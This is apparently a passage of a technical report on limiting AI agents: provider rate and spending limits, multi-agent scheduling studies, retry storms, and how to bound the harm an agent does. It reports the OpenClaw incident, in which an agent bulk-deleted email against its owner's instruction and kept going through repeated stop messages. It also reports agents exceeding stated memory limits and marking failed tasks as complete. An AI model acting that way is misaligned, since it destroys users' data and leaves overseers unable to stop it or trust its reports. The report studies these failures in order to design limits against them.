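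| Provider | Tokens counted at the start | Tokens counted in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| OpenAI | 32,000 | Not stated |
| AWS, bedrock-runtime, Claude Opus 5.5 | 35,000 | 13,000 |
| AWS, bedrock-mantle | 35,000 input | 4,000 input and 1,000 output |
| Anthropic | 3,000 input | 3,000 input and 1,000 output |

Bedrock also keeps separate allowances for each model, region and endpoint, so a customer who uses both endpoints in three regions has six allowances for one model. Anthropic's allowances for different models also add up. On 1 December 2026, an organisation in the Start tier could send 25,000 requests a minute in total by using every model in the main table. Moonshot AI's models all share a single allowance, so its customers can't raise their total by using several models.

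### Limits on growth

A client can stay under all these limits and still have requests refused because its traffic has grown too fast. In November 2026, Anthropic's documentation mentioned this only briefly, as "acceleration limits". By December, Anthropic had published the rule and called it a ramp limit. In the next minute, an organisation can use at most its highest recent per-minute usage of the model plus a fixed step. The ramp limit rises with usage until it reaches the ordinary rate limit, and falls after a quieter period, but never below a starting amount. It applies separately to input and output tokens and does not count cached reads.

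The step and the starting amount vary by model, and the error message usually states the current ramp limit and the step. As an illustration, suppose that an idle organisation with a limit of 2,000,000 input tokens a minute has a starting amount of 200,000 and a step of 100,000. It can use 200,000 tokens in the first minute, 300,000 in the second, 400,000 in the third, and so on, and it reaches the full limit in the nineteenth. In the first five minutes it gets 2,000,000 tokens through, where the rate limit alone would have allowed at least 10,000,000. In general, with starting amount g and step s, the total after n minutes is

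ng + sn(n − 1)/2

until usage reaches the rate limit.

This limits a sudden burst much more tightly than the rate limit does, especially in the first minutes, when a quick response can still prevent most of the harm. But the protection depends on the organisation's recent usage having been low, because the ramp limit applies to all its traffic for a model together. If a company's nightly job uses 1,800,000 tokens a minute and that still counts as the recent past in the morning, an agent that runs out of control at nine o'clock can immediately use nearly the whole rate limit. Anthropic doesn't say how far back the recent past goes.

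OpenAI publishes a rule of thumb instead of a formula. Once a customer's traffic reaches 1,000,000 input tokens a minute, it should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. The exact threshold varies by model and with the traffic at the time. Under this rule a customer gets from 1,000,000 to 10,000,000 tokens a minute in an hour and a half:

| Minutes since reaching 1,000,000 | Tokens per minute |
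|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 15 | 1,500,000 |
| 30 | 2,250,000 |
| 60 | 5,060,000 |
| 75 | 7,590,000 |
| 90 | 10,000,000 |

OpenAI's rule lets traffic grow in proportion to its current level, while Anthropic's step is a fixed amount. A large OpenAI customer can therefore add more tokens in 15 minutes than a small one, but the guide gives no figure for customers below 1,000,000 tokens a minute.

A program may mistake this refusal for an ordinary one, since both have the status 429, but both companies add a code to the response that identifies the cause. Anthropic advises clients to stay at a level where calls succeed and then increase their traffic by at most one step a minute. It also warns that a burst within a few seconds can count as a sharp increase, so the agents most likely to set off a ramp limit are those that all start at once, for instance when a scheduled job launches a few hundred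 of them on the hour.

Alibaba Cloud, which sells access to models from the Chinese company Alibaba, also refuses sudden surges from customers who are within their limits. It says this keeps its systems stable.

### Batches

Customers who don't need immediate answers can submit many requests together as a batch, which the provider processes when it has capacity. Anthropic's batches are not subject to ramp limits, but they have their own limit on requests per minute and a cap on the number of individual requests waiting or in progress. In the Start tier, a customer can have 200,000 requests in the queue and put up to 100,000 in one batch. Two API calls can therefore submit 200,000 requests, which would take 50 minutes at the ordinary limit of 4,000 a minute.

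The cap on the queue is a concurrency cap, since each request keeps its place until the model has processed it. OpenAI instead caps the number of queued input tokens for each model and frees them when the job is complete. OpenAI says batches don't use up the limits on ordinary calls, but doesn't mention whether its rule on growth applies to batches.

Batches suit programs whose requests can all be written in advance. They work poorly for an agent that must see the result of one action before choosing the next, because every turn would wait in the queue. A faulty script can submit hundreds of thousands of useless requests in seconds, and the only published limit on the resulting bill is the monthly spending cap.

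### Monthly spending caps

The rate limits allow a customer to spend money very quickly. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. In the Start tier, a client that uses both token limits in full spends $8 a minute on input and $8 on output, plus the cost of any cached tokens. At that speed it would spend about $690,000 in 30 days, but the monthly cap of $500 stops it after 31 minutes:

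| Tier | Spending at full speed | Monthly cap | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $16 a minute | $500 | 31 minutes |
| Build | $40 a minute | $1,000 | 25 minutes |
| Scale | $80 a minute | $200,000 | 42 hours |

The cap doesn't help anyone who notices a runaway program within 20 minutes. If nobody notices the program over a weekend, the cap limits the bill in the Start and Build tiers, while in the Scale tier the program can spend $200,000 in that time. Clients that use several models at once reach the cap sooner, because each model has its own rate limits but all models share the cap.

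When an organisation reaches its cap, Anthropic refuses all its calls until the first day of the next month, unless the organisation moves to a higher tier. The calls return a 429 error that gives no waiting time, and automatic retries fail. One runaway agent can therefore stop every other program the organisation runs on the API. To prevent this, customers can divide their organisation into workspaces and set lower limits on spending, requests and tokens for each. However, a spending limit on the default workspace might not count or stop some usage there, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The limit for the whole organisation does cover that usage.

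OpenAI raises a customer's monthly spending cap automatically as the customer spends more, and one that has paid $1,000 in total qualifies for a cap of $200,000. A customer that relies on a low cap as a safeguard may therefore lose it through continued use, but both companies let customers set a lower limit of their own.

Moonshot AI lets customers set a daily budget for each project and recommends doing so for programming tools, which may retry and call the model many times on their own. It warns that the budget may take about ten minutes to take effect because billing data arrive late. The overshoot is the spending rate multiplied by the delay, as with Cloudflare's late counters. At $16 a minute, a ten-minute delay leads to $160 of overspending, whether the budget is $10 or $1,000.

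Calls in flight can add to it. Anthropic says that usage pauses at the cap, but doesn't say what happens to answers that the model is still writing. If Anthropic let them finish, the 1,000 long answers from Claude Opus 5 in the example above could cost $3,200 at $25 per million output tokens, more than six times the monthly cap of the tier in which the customer started them.

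## Many agents under one limit: three scheduling studies of 2026

When all of an organisation's agents share the same allowances, an agent that would never reach a limit alone can have calls refused because of the others. Three studies from 2026 tested ways to share capacity among many agents or tasks. In the first, agents compete for calls to a model provider, and in the second, for memory on the machines that run the model. In the third, tasks share one ordinary computer.

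### HiveMind: a gate in front of the provider

On 15 April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started 11 copies of Claude Code at once to write test scripts for security flaws, as they report in *HIVEMIND* (2026). All 11 shared one Anthropic API key and one network proxy, a program that relays traffic. Eight agents finished, two failed when their connections dropped, and one failed after a 502 error, which a relaying server sends when it gets no valid reply. The three failures wasted about 135,000 tokens, or about 45,000 each, and 15 minutes of work. The tokens cost about $2 at $15 per million, the price the paper uses for Anthropic's Opus models.

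The researchers say that all 11 agents would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart, but they don't report a rerun that tested this. None of the three errors was a 429, so the shared network proxy may have caused them rather than Anthropic's rate limit.

HiveMind is a proxy that receives the agents' calls and schedules when to forward them. It counts requests and model tokens over a sliding minute and holds new calls while the window is full. It also reads the remaining allowance from the providers' response headers, and pauses agents when less than 10% is left and no more than two requests remain.

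HiveMind also caps the number of calls in progress and keeps adjusting the cap. The rule, additive increase and multiplicative decrease (AIMD), comes from the internet's method for preventing congestion. By default it works like this:

1. HiveMind records how long each successful call takes. At regular intervals it compares the recent average with a target, for example 2 seconds for OpenAI and 3 seconds for Anthropic.
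2. If the average is at or below the target, it raises the cap by 0.5, up to a fixed maximum.
3. If the average is above the target, it halves the cap, down to a fixed minimum.
4. If a call fails with a 429 error, a 502 error or a broken connection, it halves the cap immediately.

Suppose the cap for OpenAI is at its maximum of 10. Two errors in a row reduce it to 5 and then to 2.5, and HiveMind then needs 15 good intervals to get back to 10. The cuts are large because every call above what the provider can handle risks another failure, and the increases are small because the provider's exact capacity is unknown. The rule also treats slow answers as a sign of congestion. If the measured time includes generating the answer, a few long answers will lower the cap even when the provider has plenty of capacity.

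If at least half of the last 20 requests failed, HiveMind rejects all requests for 10 seconds, then lets one through as a test. It retries failed calls itself, with growing and partly random delays, so the agent only has to wait longer.

The researchers tested HiveMind against a simulated provider, with and without the proxy. Each simulated agent made a series of calls and died at the first error it couldn't recover from. In some scenarios the simulated provider also produced random errors:

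| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents that failed without HiveMind | With HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with slow spells | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |

The comparison favours the proxy, because the agents without it gave up at the first refusal. Many real clients retry, including those built on OpenAI's official libraries. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying on their own would all retry at the same time and be refused again. This is plausible, but they didn't test such agents.

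The HiveMind study repeated the 11-agent scenario with parts of the system switched off to find out which ones mattered. Without retries, 7 of the 11 agents died. With only a cap on calls in progress, 9 died. Without the AIMD rule, 1 died, and without either the cap or the tracking of rate limits, none did. The complete system lost no agents in this test but had lost two in the same scenario in the main test. Chance alone can therefore change the result by two agents, so the study can't show whether the AIMD rule helped. The effect of retries is much larger than this chance variation.

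The researchers also ran 10 agents against small models on local servers. No agent failed with or without the HiveMind proxy, because the servers queued the calls themselves. The test confirmed only that the proxy adds less than 3 milliseconds per request.

For ten runs of the whole test suite a day, the HiveMind paper estimates that tokens used by agents that later died would cost $6.55 without HiveMind and $0.24 with it, at the Opus price. It extrapolates to hundreds of dollars a day for 20 to 50 agents working continuously, but doesn't measure this. HiveMind also takes longer, because it makes agents wait for the window instead of letting them fail quickly. By default, it limits Anthropic calls to 50 requests a minute and 5 in progress at once. A customer in today's Start tier, with 4,000 requests a minute for Opus 5.5, could use only an eightieth of that allowance until someone changed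 the setting.

### Agents that are refused together return together

Suppose 100 agents call a service at the same moment and it rejects every call. If each agent retries after two seconds, all 100 calls arrive together again and the service rejects most of them. Engineers call this a retry storm or a thundering herd.

Exponential backoff alone doesn't stop agents from retrying at the same time. If 100 agents each wait 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8, they return together after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. The waves come further apart, but each shrinks only by the few agents that got through. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) therefore recommends adding random jitter, and refers to *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, a post by the AWS engineer Marc Brooker. According to a note added to the post in 2023, most of AWS's client libraries now support backoff with jitter.

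In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested a system that moves conversations to a second model provider when the first one fails. Both work for a company that sells such a system. They ran 100 conversations at once, but the second provider, Google's free tier, allowed only 15 requests a minute. Each refused conversation tried again after exactly two seconds, which caused a retry storm of up to 3,000 attempts a minute, 200 times the limit. The provider kept refusing requests, and the system's proxy eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

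A storm like this can keep a provider locked if refused calls count towards the limit, as they do on OpenAI's API, because the storm then uses up every new window by itself. If refused calls don't count, 15 conversations still get through every minute, and all 100 are served in about six minutes.

Pandey and Singh changed the delay to 2ᵃ seconds plus a random fraction of a second, where a is the number of earlier attempts, with a maximum of 30 seconds. They report that this stopped the crashes. But their final runs used Anthropic as the second provider, because Google's limit was too low for 100 conversations. Those runs therefore don't show that the new delay works against a limit of 15 calls a minute. It probably wouldn't have been enough, because the system allowed at most five attempts, and five delays add up to no more than 36 seconds. In that time a limit of 15 calls a minute admits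 15 calls, or 30 if a fixed window resets in between, so at least 70 of the 100 conversations would have run out of attempts.

A random delay spreads demand out but doesn't reduce it, and the delay must be long compared with the provider's rate-limit window. A random fraction of a second separates agents that overload a server for an instant, but it does little when the window is a minute long. *RetryGuard* (2025) compared several retry rules on an overloaded database, including the three offered by AWS's library for Python. All completed a similar number of writes, so retries beyond the point of saturation only added load.

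Programs can cause the same problem without any AI. In September 2025, Cloudflare's dashboard, where customers change their settings, was partly or wholly unavailable for 75 minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), a bug made the dashboard repeat one request many times, which helped overload the service that checks permissions. When engineers restarted this service, every open dashboard tried to log in again at once and overloaded it a second time. The engineers added a temporary rate limit, and the dashboard recovered fully 11 minutes later, when they reversed a faulty change. Cloudflare then planned to add random delays to the dashboard's retries. It also decided to label retries, because the bug had been harder to find when engineers could not tell them from new requests.

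### CONCUR: agents that need more memory as they work

HiveMind's agents share a provider's allowance, whereas *CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator that runs a model on its own GPUs and wants a large batch of agents to finish as soon as possible.

The server keeps its cache of processed conversations, called the KV cache, in GPU memory. An agent's conversation grows with every step, and so does the cache space it needs. When the memory is full, the server usually discards the least recently used data, which is often the cache of an agent waiting for a tool to finish. When the tool replies, the server has to process that agent's whole history again, and it makes room by discarding the cache of another waiting agent.

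In a recorded run of agents using DeepSeek-V3, memory stayed 80 to 100% full after a short initial phase, but the server found less and less of the data it needed there. This second phase lasted over 90% of the run, and repeated processing took 49.1% of the total time. Adding agents during this phase made the whole batch slower.

A fixed cap on the number of agents handles this badly. Suppose the memory holds 600,000 tokens, and each agent's context grows from 2,000 tokens to 12,000. The memory then has room for 300 agents at the start but only 50 at the end. A cap of 300 leads to constant discarding later, while a cap of 50 leaves five-sixths of the memory empty at the start. The agents also progress at different speeds, so no schedule fixed in advance fits them all.

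CONCUR therefore adjusts the cap while the agents work. It monitors the share of cache memory in use and the hit rate, which is the share of needed context that the server finds in the cache. If memory use is below 20%, it allows two more agents. If memory use is above 50% and the hit rate is below 20%, it halves the number of agents. Otherwise it changes nothing, so a full cache is acceptable as long as the hit rate is at least 20%. CONCUR pauses an agent only between steps, never in the middle of an answer, and the agent keeps its state until it resumes.

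The researchers compared CONCUR with the serving program SGLang on its own, with SGLang plus a fixed cap on requests, and with HiCache, which moves discarded cache to ordinary memory instead of deleting it. The table gives the seconds each needed to finish a batch on Nvidia H100 GPUs:

| Model | Agents in batch | GPUs | SGLang | Fixed cap on requests | HiCache | CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
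| Qwen3-32B | 256 | 8 | 1,480 | 2,049 | 976 | 362 |
| Qwen3-32B | 256 | 4 | 2,213 | 1,089 | 1,678 | 757 |
| Qwen3-32B | 256 | 2 | 2,527 | 1,383 | 1,112 | 846 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 16 | 873 | 861 | 2,559 | 521 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32 | 16 | 1,226 | 1,367 | 2,277 | 1,018 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40 | 16 | 3,877 | 2,903 | 2,320 | 2,043 |

Chen and colleagues' headline result is from the first row, where CONCUR was 4.09 times as fast as SGLang alone. Against the best alternative in each row, it was 1.14 to 2.7 times as fast. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B on two GPUs, they compared CONCUR with fixed caps of 30, 32, 64 and 128 and reported an advantage of 1.5 to 2.9 times.

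The thresholds matter a great deal. On eight GPUs, lowering the lower threshold for memory use from 20% to 10% increased the time from 362 seconds to 2,894, about twice as long as with no control. Raising the upper threshold from 50% to 80% increased it to 1,898. These tests used the same Qwen3-32B configurations that produced the largest gains, so those gains may somewhat overstate the benefit. With the same thresholds on DeepSeek-V3, CONCUR still won every comparison, though by less. An operator with other models and tasks would have to check the thresholds before relying on them.

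### AOS-Bench: letting the agent decide how much to take on

In HiveMind and CONCUR, a program outside the agents decides how many can work at once. AOS-Bench, a benchmark by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), leaves that decision to the agent. Tasks such as compiling a program or processing data arrive over time on a shared machine with four processor cores and 8 GiB of memory. The agent sees the tasks that have arrived and can claim any number of them or hand them to sub-agents. At the end, separate test programs score the results, with partial credit for some tasks.

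The medium workloads have 10 tasks each, and the heavy ones have 20 tasks that arrive over an hour, with a limit of four hours. The researchers ran each workload three times with five systems and compared the scores with those for the same tasks done one at a time on a fresh machine. On the heavy workloads, every system scored lower on the shared machine, with drops from 13.0 points (Claude Opus 5, from 75.5% to 62.5%) to 22.7 points (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 58.1% to 35.4%).

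GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was also tested with all 20 heavy tasks released at once. Its success rate was 29.9%, compared with 44.4% when the tasks arrived gradually. The agent claimed tasks sooner, after a median of 327 seconds instead of 1,190, but its runs exceeded the memory allocation in 7 of 15 cases, compared with 2 of 15 with gradual arrivals.

Some of this gap comes from the scoring. The agent's instructions stated the 8 GiB limit, but the system didn't enforce it. Instead, any task completed after a run first exceeded the limit scored zero. With gradual arrivals, this rule alone reduced the share of tasks that GLM-5.3 fully solved from 49% to 42%, and the reduction was probably larger in the all-at-once runs. On a machine with a hard limit, the operating system would have killed some of the programs, which might have lowered the share either more or less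 than the rule did. The comparison covers one model and one arrival pattern.

The researchers then gave GLM-5.3 four ways of organising its work, with tasks arriving gradually:

| Policy | Success, medium | Success, heavy | Heavy tasks claimed | Heavy tasks reported complete that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 39.5% | 28.6% | 30.0% | 80.4% |
| Two tasks at a time | 56.6% | 42.8% | 53.6% | 87.4% |
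| The agent decides | 53.9% | 44.4% | 75.9% | 78.7% |
| The agent decides, with written guidance | 60.2% | 39.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

Working on one task at a time was clearly the worst policy, and allowing ten hours instead of four closed only 26% of the gap between it and the agent's own management. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, and a second task can use the machine during that wait. Under every policy, the processors were more than 70% idle at the median while tasks were waiting, so a shortage of processing power doesn't explain the lost tasks.

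A fixed cap of two did nearly as well as the agent's own management on the heavy workloads and slightly better on the medium ones. Under the cap, the agent claimed far fewer heavy tasks, but a larger share of what it reported as finished passed. The written guidance led the agent to take on more heavy tasks, and its score fell.

This seems to contradict CONCUR, where fixed caps lost to an adaptive one. But CONCUR measures memory directly and adjusts the cap by rule, while in AOS-Bench a language model decides how many tasks to run from the information available to it. CONCUR also ran 256 agents, while AOS-Bench ran at most 20 tasks. With only five heavy workloads, the 1.6-point difference between running two tasks at a time and letting the agent choose could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues tested no cap above two and no adaptive rule like CONCUR's, so their result supports using a simple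 cap over none, but doesn't show that two is the right number.

The agent's choice also varied between identical runs. On one heavy workload, GLM-5.3 claimed 20 tasks in one run and 8 in each of the other two. Kimi-K3 completed 30, 6 and 30 tasks in three runs of a 30-task workload. Claude Opus 5 peaked at 6 simultaneous tasks in one heavy run and 19 in another. An operator who leaves the decision to the agent therefore can't predict how many tasks it will take on at once.

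### Harm to people outside the system

All three studies measured whether agents finish their work, how fast they finish it, or both. None measured harm to third parties, which better scheduling can increase. In the harm bound from the first section, N(R) is the number of actions that get through before someone stops the agents. A HiveMind agent that survives having its requests refused keeps acting, and a CONCUR batch that finishes in a quarter of the time performs its actions four times as fast.

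An adaptive cap also can't serve as C in a worst-case calculation, since it rises whenever the provider responds quickly, whether or not anyone is watching the agents. The bound has to use the highest value the cap can reach. For HiveMind's Anthropic setting that is 5 calls in progress, which together with the sliding window allows 50 calls in a minute. CONCUR's rule has no maximum, so the bound is the number of agents in the batch. HiveMind's emergency stop reacts to failed calls, so a burst of successful deletions would never trigger it.

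HiveMind could limit harm directly through its token budget, which gives each agent a set number of model tokens from a common pool. HiveMind warns the agent at 85% of its budget and stops it at 100%, after saving its state. Unlike the credits in a token bucket, the budget does not refill. If every turn uses at least 5,000 tokens, an agent with a budget of 500,000 gets at most 100 turns, however long it takes anyone to notice a problem. As with any limit on model calls, a single turn may still order many actions. The tests that switched off parts of HiveMind did not cover the token budget.

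AOS-Bench offers some evidence on limits that exist only as instructions. The agents' instructions called the allocation of processors and memory the only hardware constraint that mattered, yet Kimi-K3 exceeded the memory limit in 6 of 15 heavy runs, Claude Opus 5 in 3 and GPT-5.6-sol in none. These overruns don't show that the agents ignored the limit, because an agent may not notice how much memory its programs use. Half of the 12 overruns across all five systems happened on one workload, where a single task needs about 5 GiB by itself. An agent told to send no more than 50 emails an hour could likewise exceed its limit without noticing if it sends them through a script it doesn't monitor, whereas a limiter outside the agent doesn't depend on what the agent notices.

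A person who relies on an agent's own reports may also respond late. Under the four GLM-5.3 policies, 9.4% to 23.2% of the tasks reported as complete failed the tests.

Limits on parallel work also don't stop one task from overwriting another's result. Three AOS-Bench tasks save their results under the same file name. Five medium workloads contained two of these tasks, and the two never both passed in 75 runs, although each can pass alone, because the file held only one result by the time the tests ran. That was a mistake in the benchmark, but a user could make the same one and lose a file even if the agent did one task at a time. Agyemang and colleagues acknowledge that HiveMind doesn't coordinate what agents do to files or through their tools.

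Retries carry a more direct risk when the call does something in the world. Repeating a request for text only uses more tokens, but repeating a payment that timed out may pay twice, because the first attempt may have succeeded before the connection failed. Services can prevent this with an idempotency key, a label that the client sends again with each retry so that the service performs the request only once. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the key on four invented software tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the correct key in all 40 decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 when a second, irrelevant key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". If software stored the key and attached it to every retry, the model would not have to choose.

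## Deletions faster than their owner could stop them: the OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 an AI agent kept running commands to delete email while its owner, Summer Yue, told it to stop. Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, a field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform created by Peter Steinberger, on a Mac mini.

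### What Yue's posts document

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account from the social network X. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and reading it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary because the whole is too long for the model to process at once. Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

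Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash email in bulk, one of which contains the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 PM she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she told the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

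The usual count of lost emails, over 200, comes from press reports. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, and TechBriefly (2026) attribute it to Yue, but the number doesn't appear in the posts they quote. In its reply to Yue, the agent mentioned "hundreds", some trashed and some archived. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

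These figures put the response time, R, at more than about three minutes, because that much time passed between Yue's first and last messages and she then still had to reach the computer. We can't calculate the speed of the deletions, because nobody has published when they began or ended.

### Instructions that disappear

Yue's instruction was the mailbox's only safeguard, and it was part of the conversation that the software compressed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. In 100 sessions, they told an agent to suggest deletions but not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted no emails in any session before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue, without authorising anything, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

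The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions. Of all 100 summaries, 75 dropped it and 25 kept it, so the agent deleted emails in about 37% of the sessions that lost the instruction and 8% of those that kept it. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so repetition helps but doesn't work as a limit.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested Claude Code's summarising prompt on 20 real agent configurations and found that 53% of safety rules survived one round of compaction and 10% survived five. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of instructions by extracting them into a separate list, which the software attached to each summary.

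Yue's messages also had to pass through the agent to take effect. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded stop command, the plain word "stop". None of her four messages was that word alone. A person in a panic is unlikely to remember the exact command, so a stop button should act on the limiter and cut the agent's allowance to zero, whatever the model does with the message.

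### The same burst under five limiters

Suppose Yue had placed a limiter between the agent and her mailbox and set it to 60 deletions a minute. The next table was calculated for this reference from the bounds in the earlier sections, assuming the timing that lets the most deletions through. A concurrency cap has no rate to set, so its limit here is 10 slots, which would sustain 60 actions a minute if each took 10 seconds, but in this example each deletion takes half a second.

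| Limiter | First instant | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | Time until the 200th deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 120 | 120 | 360 | 2 minutes |
| Sliding log | 60 | 60 | 300 | 3 minutes |
| Sliding counter | 60 | 70 | 360 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Token bucket, b = 60 | 60 | 70 | 360 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Cap of 10 calls in progress | 10 | 200 | 6,000 | 9.5 seconds |

The token bucket lets 60 deletions through at once and the other 140 at one a second, which takes 140 seconds, less time than Yue spent typing. None of the five limits would have been sure to prevent the reported loss, although 60 deletions a minute sounds modest for a computer program.

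After five minutes, the four limiters with a rate of 60 a minute differ by at most a fifth, while the cap has let through more than sixteen times as many deletions as any of them. But the cap has by far the smallest initial burst. An operator can get both advantages by requiring each deletion to have a slot and a credit. The number that gets through is then at most the lower of the two bounds for every T:

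N(T) ≤ min(b + rT, C × ⌈T/d⌉).

With these settings, at most 10 deletions pass in the first instant, 40 in two seconds and 60 in three. After that, the token bucket is the stricter limit, and the total after five minutes is at most 360. Three seconds is too short for a person to stop the deletions, so giving them time to do so requires a smaller b and a lower r.

### Setting the limit from the tolerable loss

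The harm bound from the first section gives a way to choose those numbers. During the response time, a token bucket admits at most b + rR actions. If M is the largest loss the owner is willing to accept, measured in actions, the settings must satisfy

b + r × R ≤ M.

The whole burst can pass at once, so the capacity b must be below M even if someone responds immediately. The refill rate can then be at most (M − b)/R. If the agent holds K keys with separate buckets, each bucket must meet both limits with M/K in place of M.

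For deletions, suppose that losing 50 emails would be annoying but tolerable, and that b is 10. The highest acceptable refill rate depends on how quickly somebody can stop the agent:

| Response time, R | Highest refill rate, r | Time to delete 1,000 emails legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40 a minute | 25 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 8 a minute | 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 40 an hour | 25 hours |
| 8 hours | 5 an hour | 8 days |

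R includes the time to notice the problem, try fixes that fail and reach one that works. Yue was watching, and it still took her more than a few minutes. For an agent that works overnight, R is the time until its owner wakes up. By the same rule, a given limit leaves a person at most (M − b)/r to respond. With 60 deletions a minute, a capacity of 60 and a tolerable loss of 100, that is 40 seconds.

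An automatic stop can make R much shorter, but only if it detects the damage early. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents working for one company with a $250,000 risk limit. A price alert made them all want to buy during the same 50 time steps. With no shared control, the company's losses averaged 2.4 times the limit. A circuit breaker halted all purchases when the recorded losses reached the limit. If losses registered instantly, it kept them to 1.03 times the limit. If they registered 50 steps late, they reached 2.2 times the limit, because nearly all the purchases had gone through by then.

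### One request, many deletions

The table of five limiters assumed that the limiter counts every deleted email, but most limiters count something less directly tied to the harm, such as model calls. The agent's commands in Yue's screenshot acted on many emails at once. A model writes such a command in one reply, which a limit on model calls counts once, however many emails the command deletes.

The speed of some reported incidents suggests the same pattern. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at about 466 a second. A model can't make a separate decision every two milliseconds, so if the figures are right, single commands must have removed many files each. A token bucket of 60 a minute might not have refused any model calls, but applied to file deletions it would have allowed at most 163 in that time, 60 from a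 full bucket and 103 from refills.

Moving the limiter to the mail service doesn't solve the problem if one request can carry many messages. Google limits programs that use Gmail in quota units, which stand for the resources a request uses. Each user of a program gets 6,000 units a minute. According to Nylas, which publishes guides to email programming, Gmail offers two methods that handle one message each and two that handle up to 1,000. Dividing the allowance by the price of each method gives the most messages a program can remove in a minute:

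| Method | Units per request | Messages per request | Messages per minute within quota | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one message to the trash | 20 | 1 | 300 | For 30 days |
| Delete one message permanently | 10 | 1 | 600 | No |
| Move a batch to the trash | 50 | 1,000 | 120,000 | For 30 days |
| Delete a batch permanently | 50 | 1,000 | 120,000 | No |

A program also has to look up which messages to delete. Nylas calculates that finding and permanently deleting 25,000 messages uses 1,500 units, so the quota lets a program find and delete about 100,000 a minute. All the emails typically reported in Yue's incident would fit into one batch request, which uses less than 1% of a minute's allowance.

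Gmail's quota units are a reasonable measure of its workload but a poor measure of harm. Permanently deleting one message uses half as many units as moving it to the trash. Sending one email uses 100 units, the same as permanently deleting 2,000 messages in two batches.

Google began to introduce these quotas in May 2026, after the incident and after it had launched tools for agents. Its reasons included API abuse and unintended large-scale data egress (data leaving the service). De Mello's *Email API Rate Limits* lists an older default of 250 units per user per second, or 15,000 a minute. Both the old and new quotas are far too high to protect an ordinary mailbox from deletion.

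### Counting effects instead of calls

The remedy is to weight each request by what it does. In a weighted token bucket with capacity b and refill rate r, an action that uses c credits can pass at most (b + rT)/c times in time T. A mailbox limiter might deduct one credit for each message moved to the trash and 20 for each message deleted permanently. With a capacity of 20 credits and a refill of 4 a minute, an agent could trash at most 40 messages in five minutes, or permanently delete two.

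A batch of 1,000 would need at least 1,000 credits, more than the bucket can hold, so the limiter would always refuse it. The agent could split the batch into smaller ones, but they would use the same number of credits in total. A limit on requests instead encourages the largest possible batch.

To count a request correctly against the limit, the limiter has to know how many messages the request affects before letting it through. This is easy when the request lists its messages, but a command to trash everything older than 15 February gives no number, so the limiter would have to run the search and count the results before deciding whether to allow it. The limiter also has to hold the mailbox password or key, because an agent with its own copy could contact Gmail directly.

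Mohammadi's simulation compared these approaches for financial harm. Each of the 50 agents could spend up to $50,000 per purchase and had its own rate limit. No purchase broke these limits, but the company exceeded its total risk limit in all 300 runs. The individual limits were enough for ten agents, but with a thousand agents, losses reached 48 times the company's limit.

The alternative was a shared budget that deducted 52% of each purchase's value before the purchase went through. That percentage was a cautious estimate of what the company couldn't recover if it cancelled. Losses then averaged 0.48 times the limit and never exceeded the limit. Mohammadi also simulated an attacker who split a $1,500,000 transfer into many orders, each below the per-purchase cap. The separate limits let the whole sum through, while the shared budget let through $459,000 no matter how finely the attacker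 split the transfer.

The budget did well partly because the simulation gave it accurate prices. When Mohammadi halved the charges, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When the attacking agents could label final transfers as refundable, that share rose to 77%. Agents therefore shouldn't classify their own actions. In Mohammadi's design, a trusted registry assigns the class from the tool and the request, and charges anything it doesn't recognise at the highest matching price.

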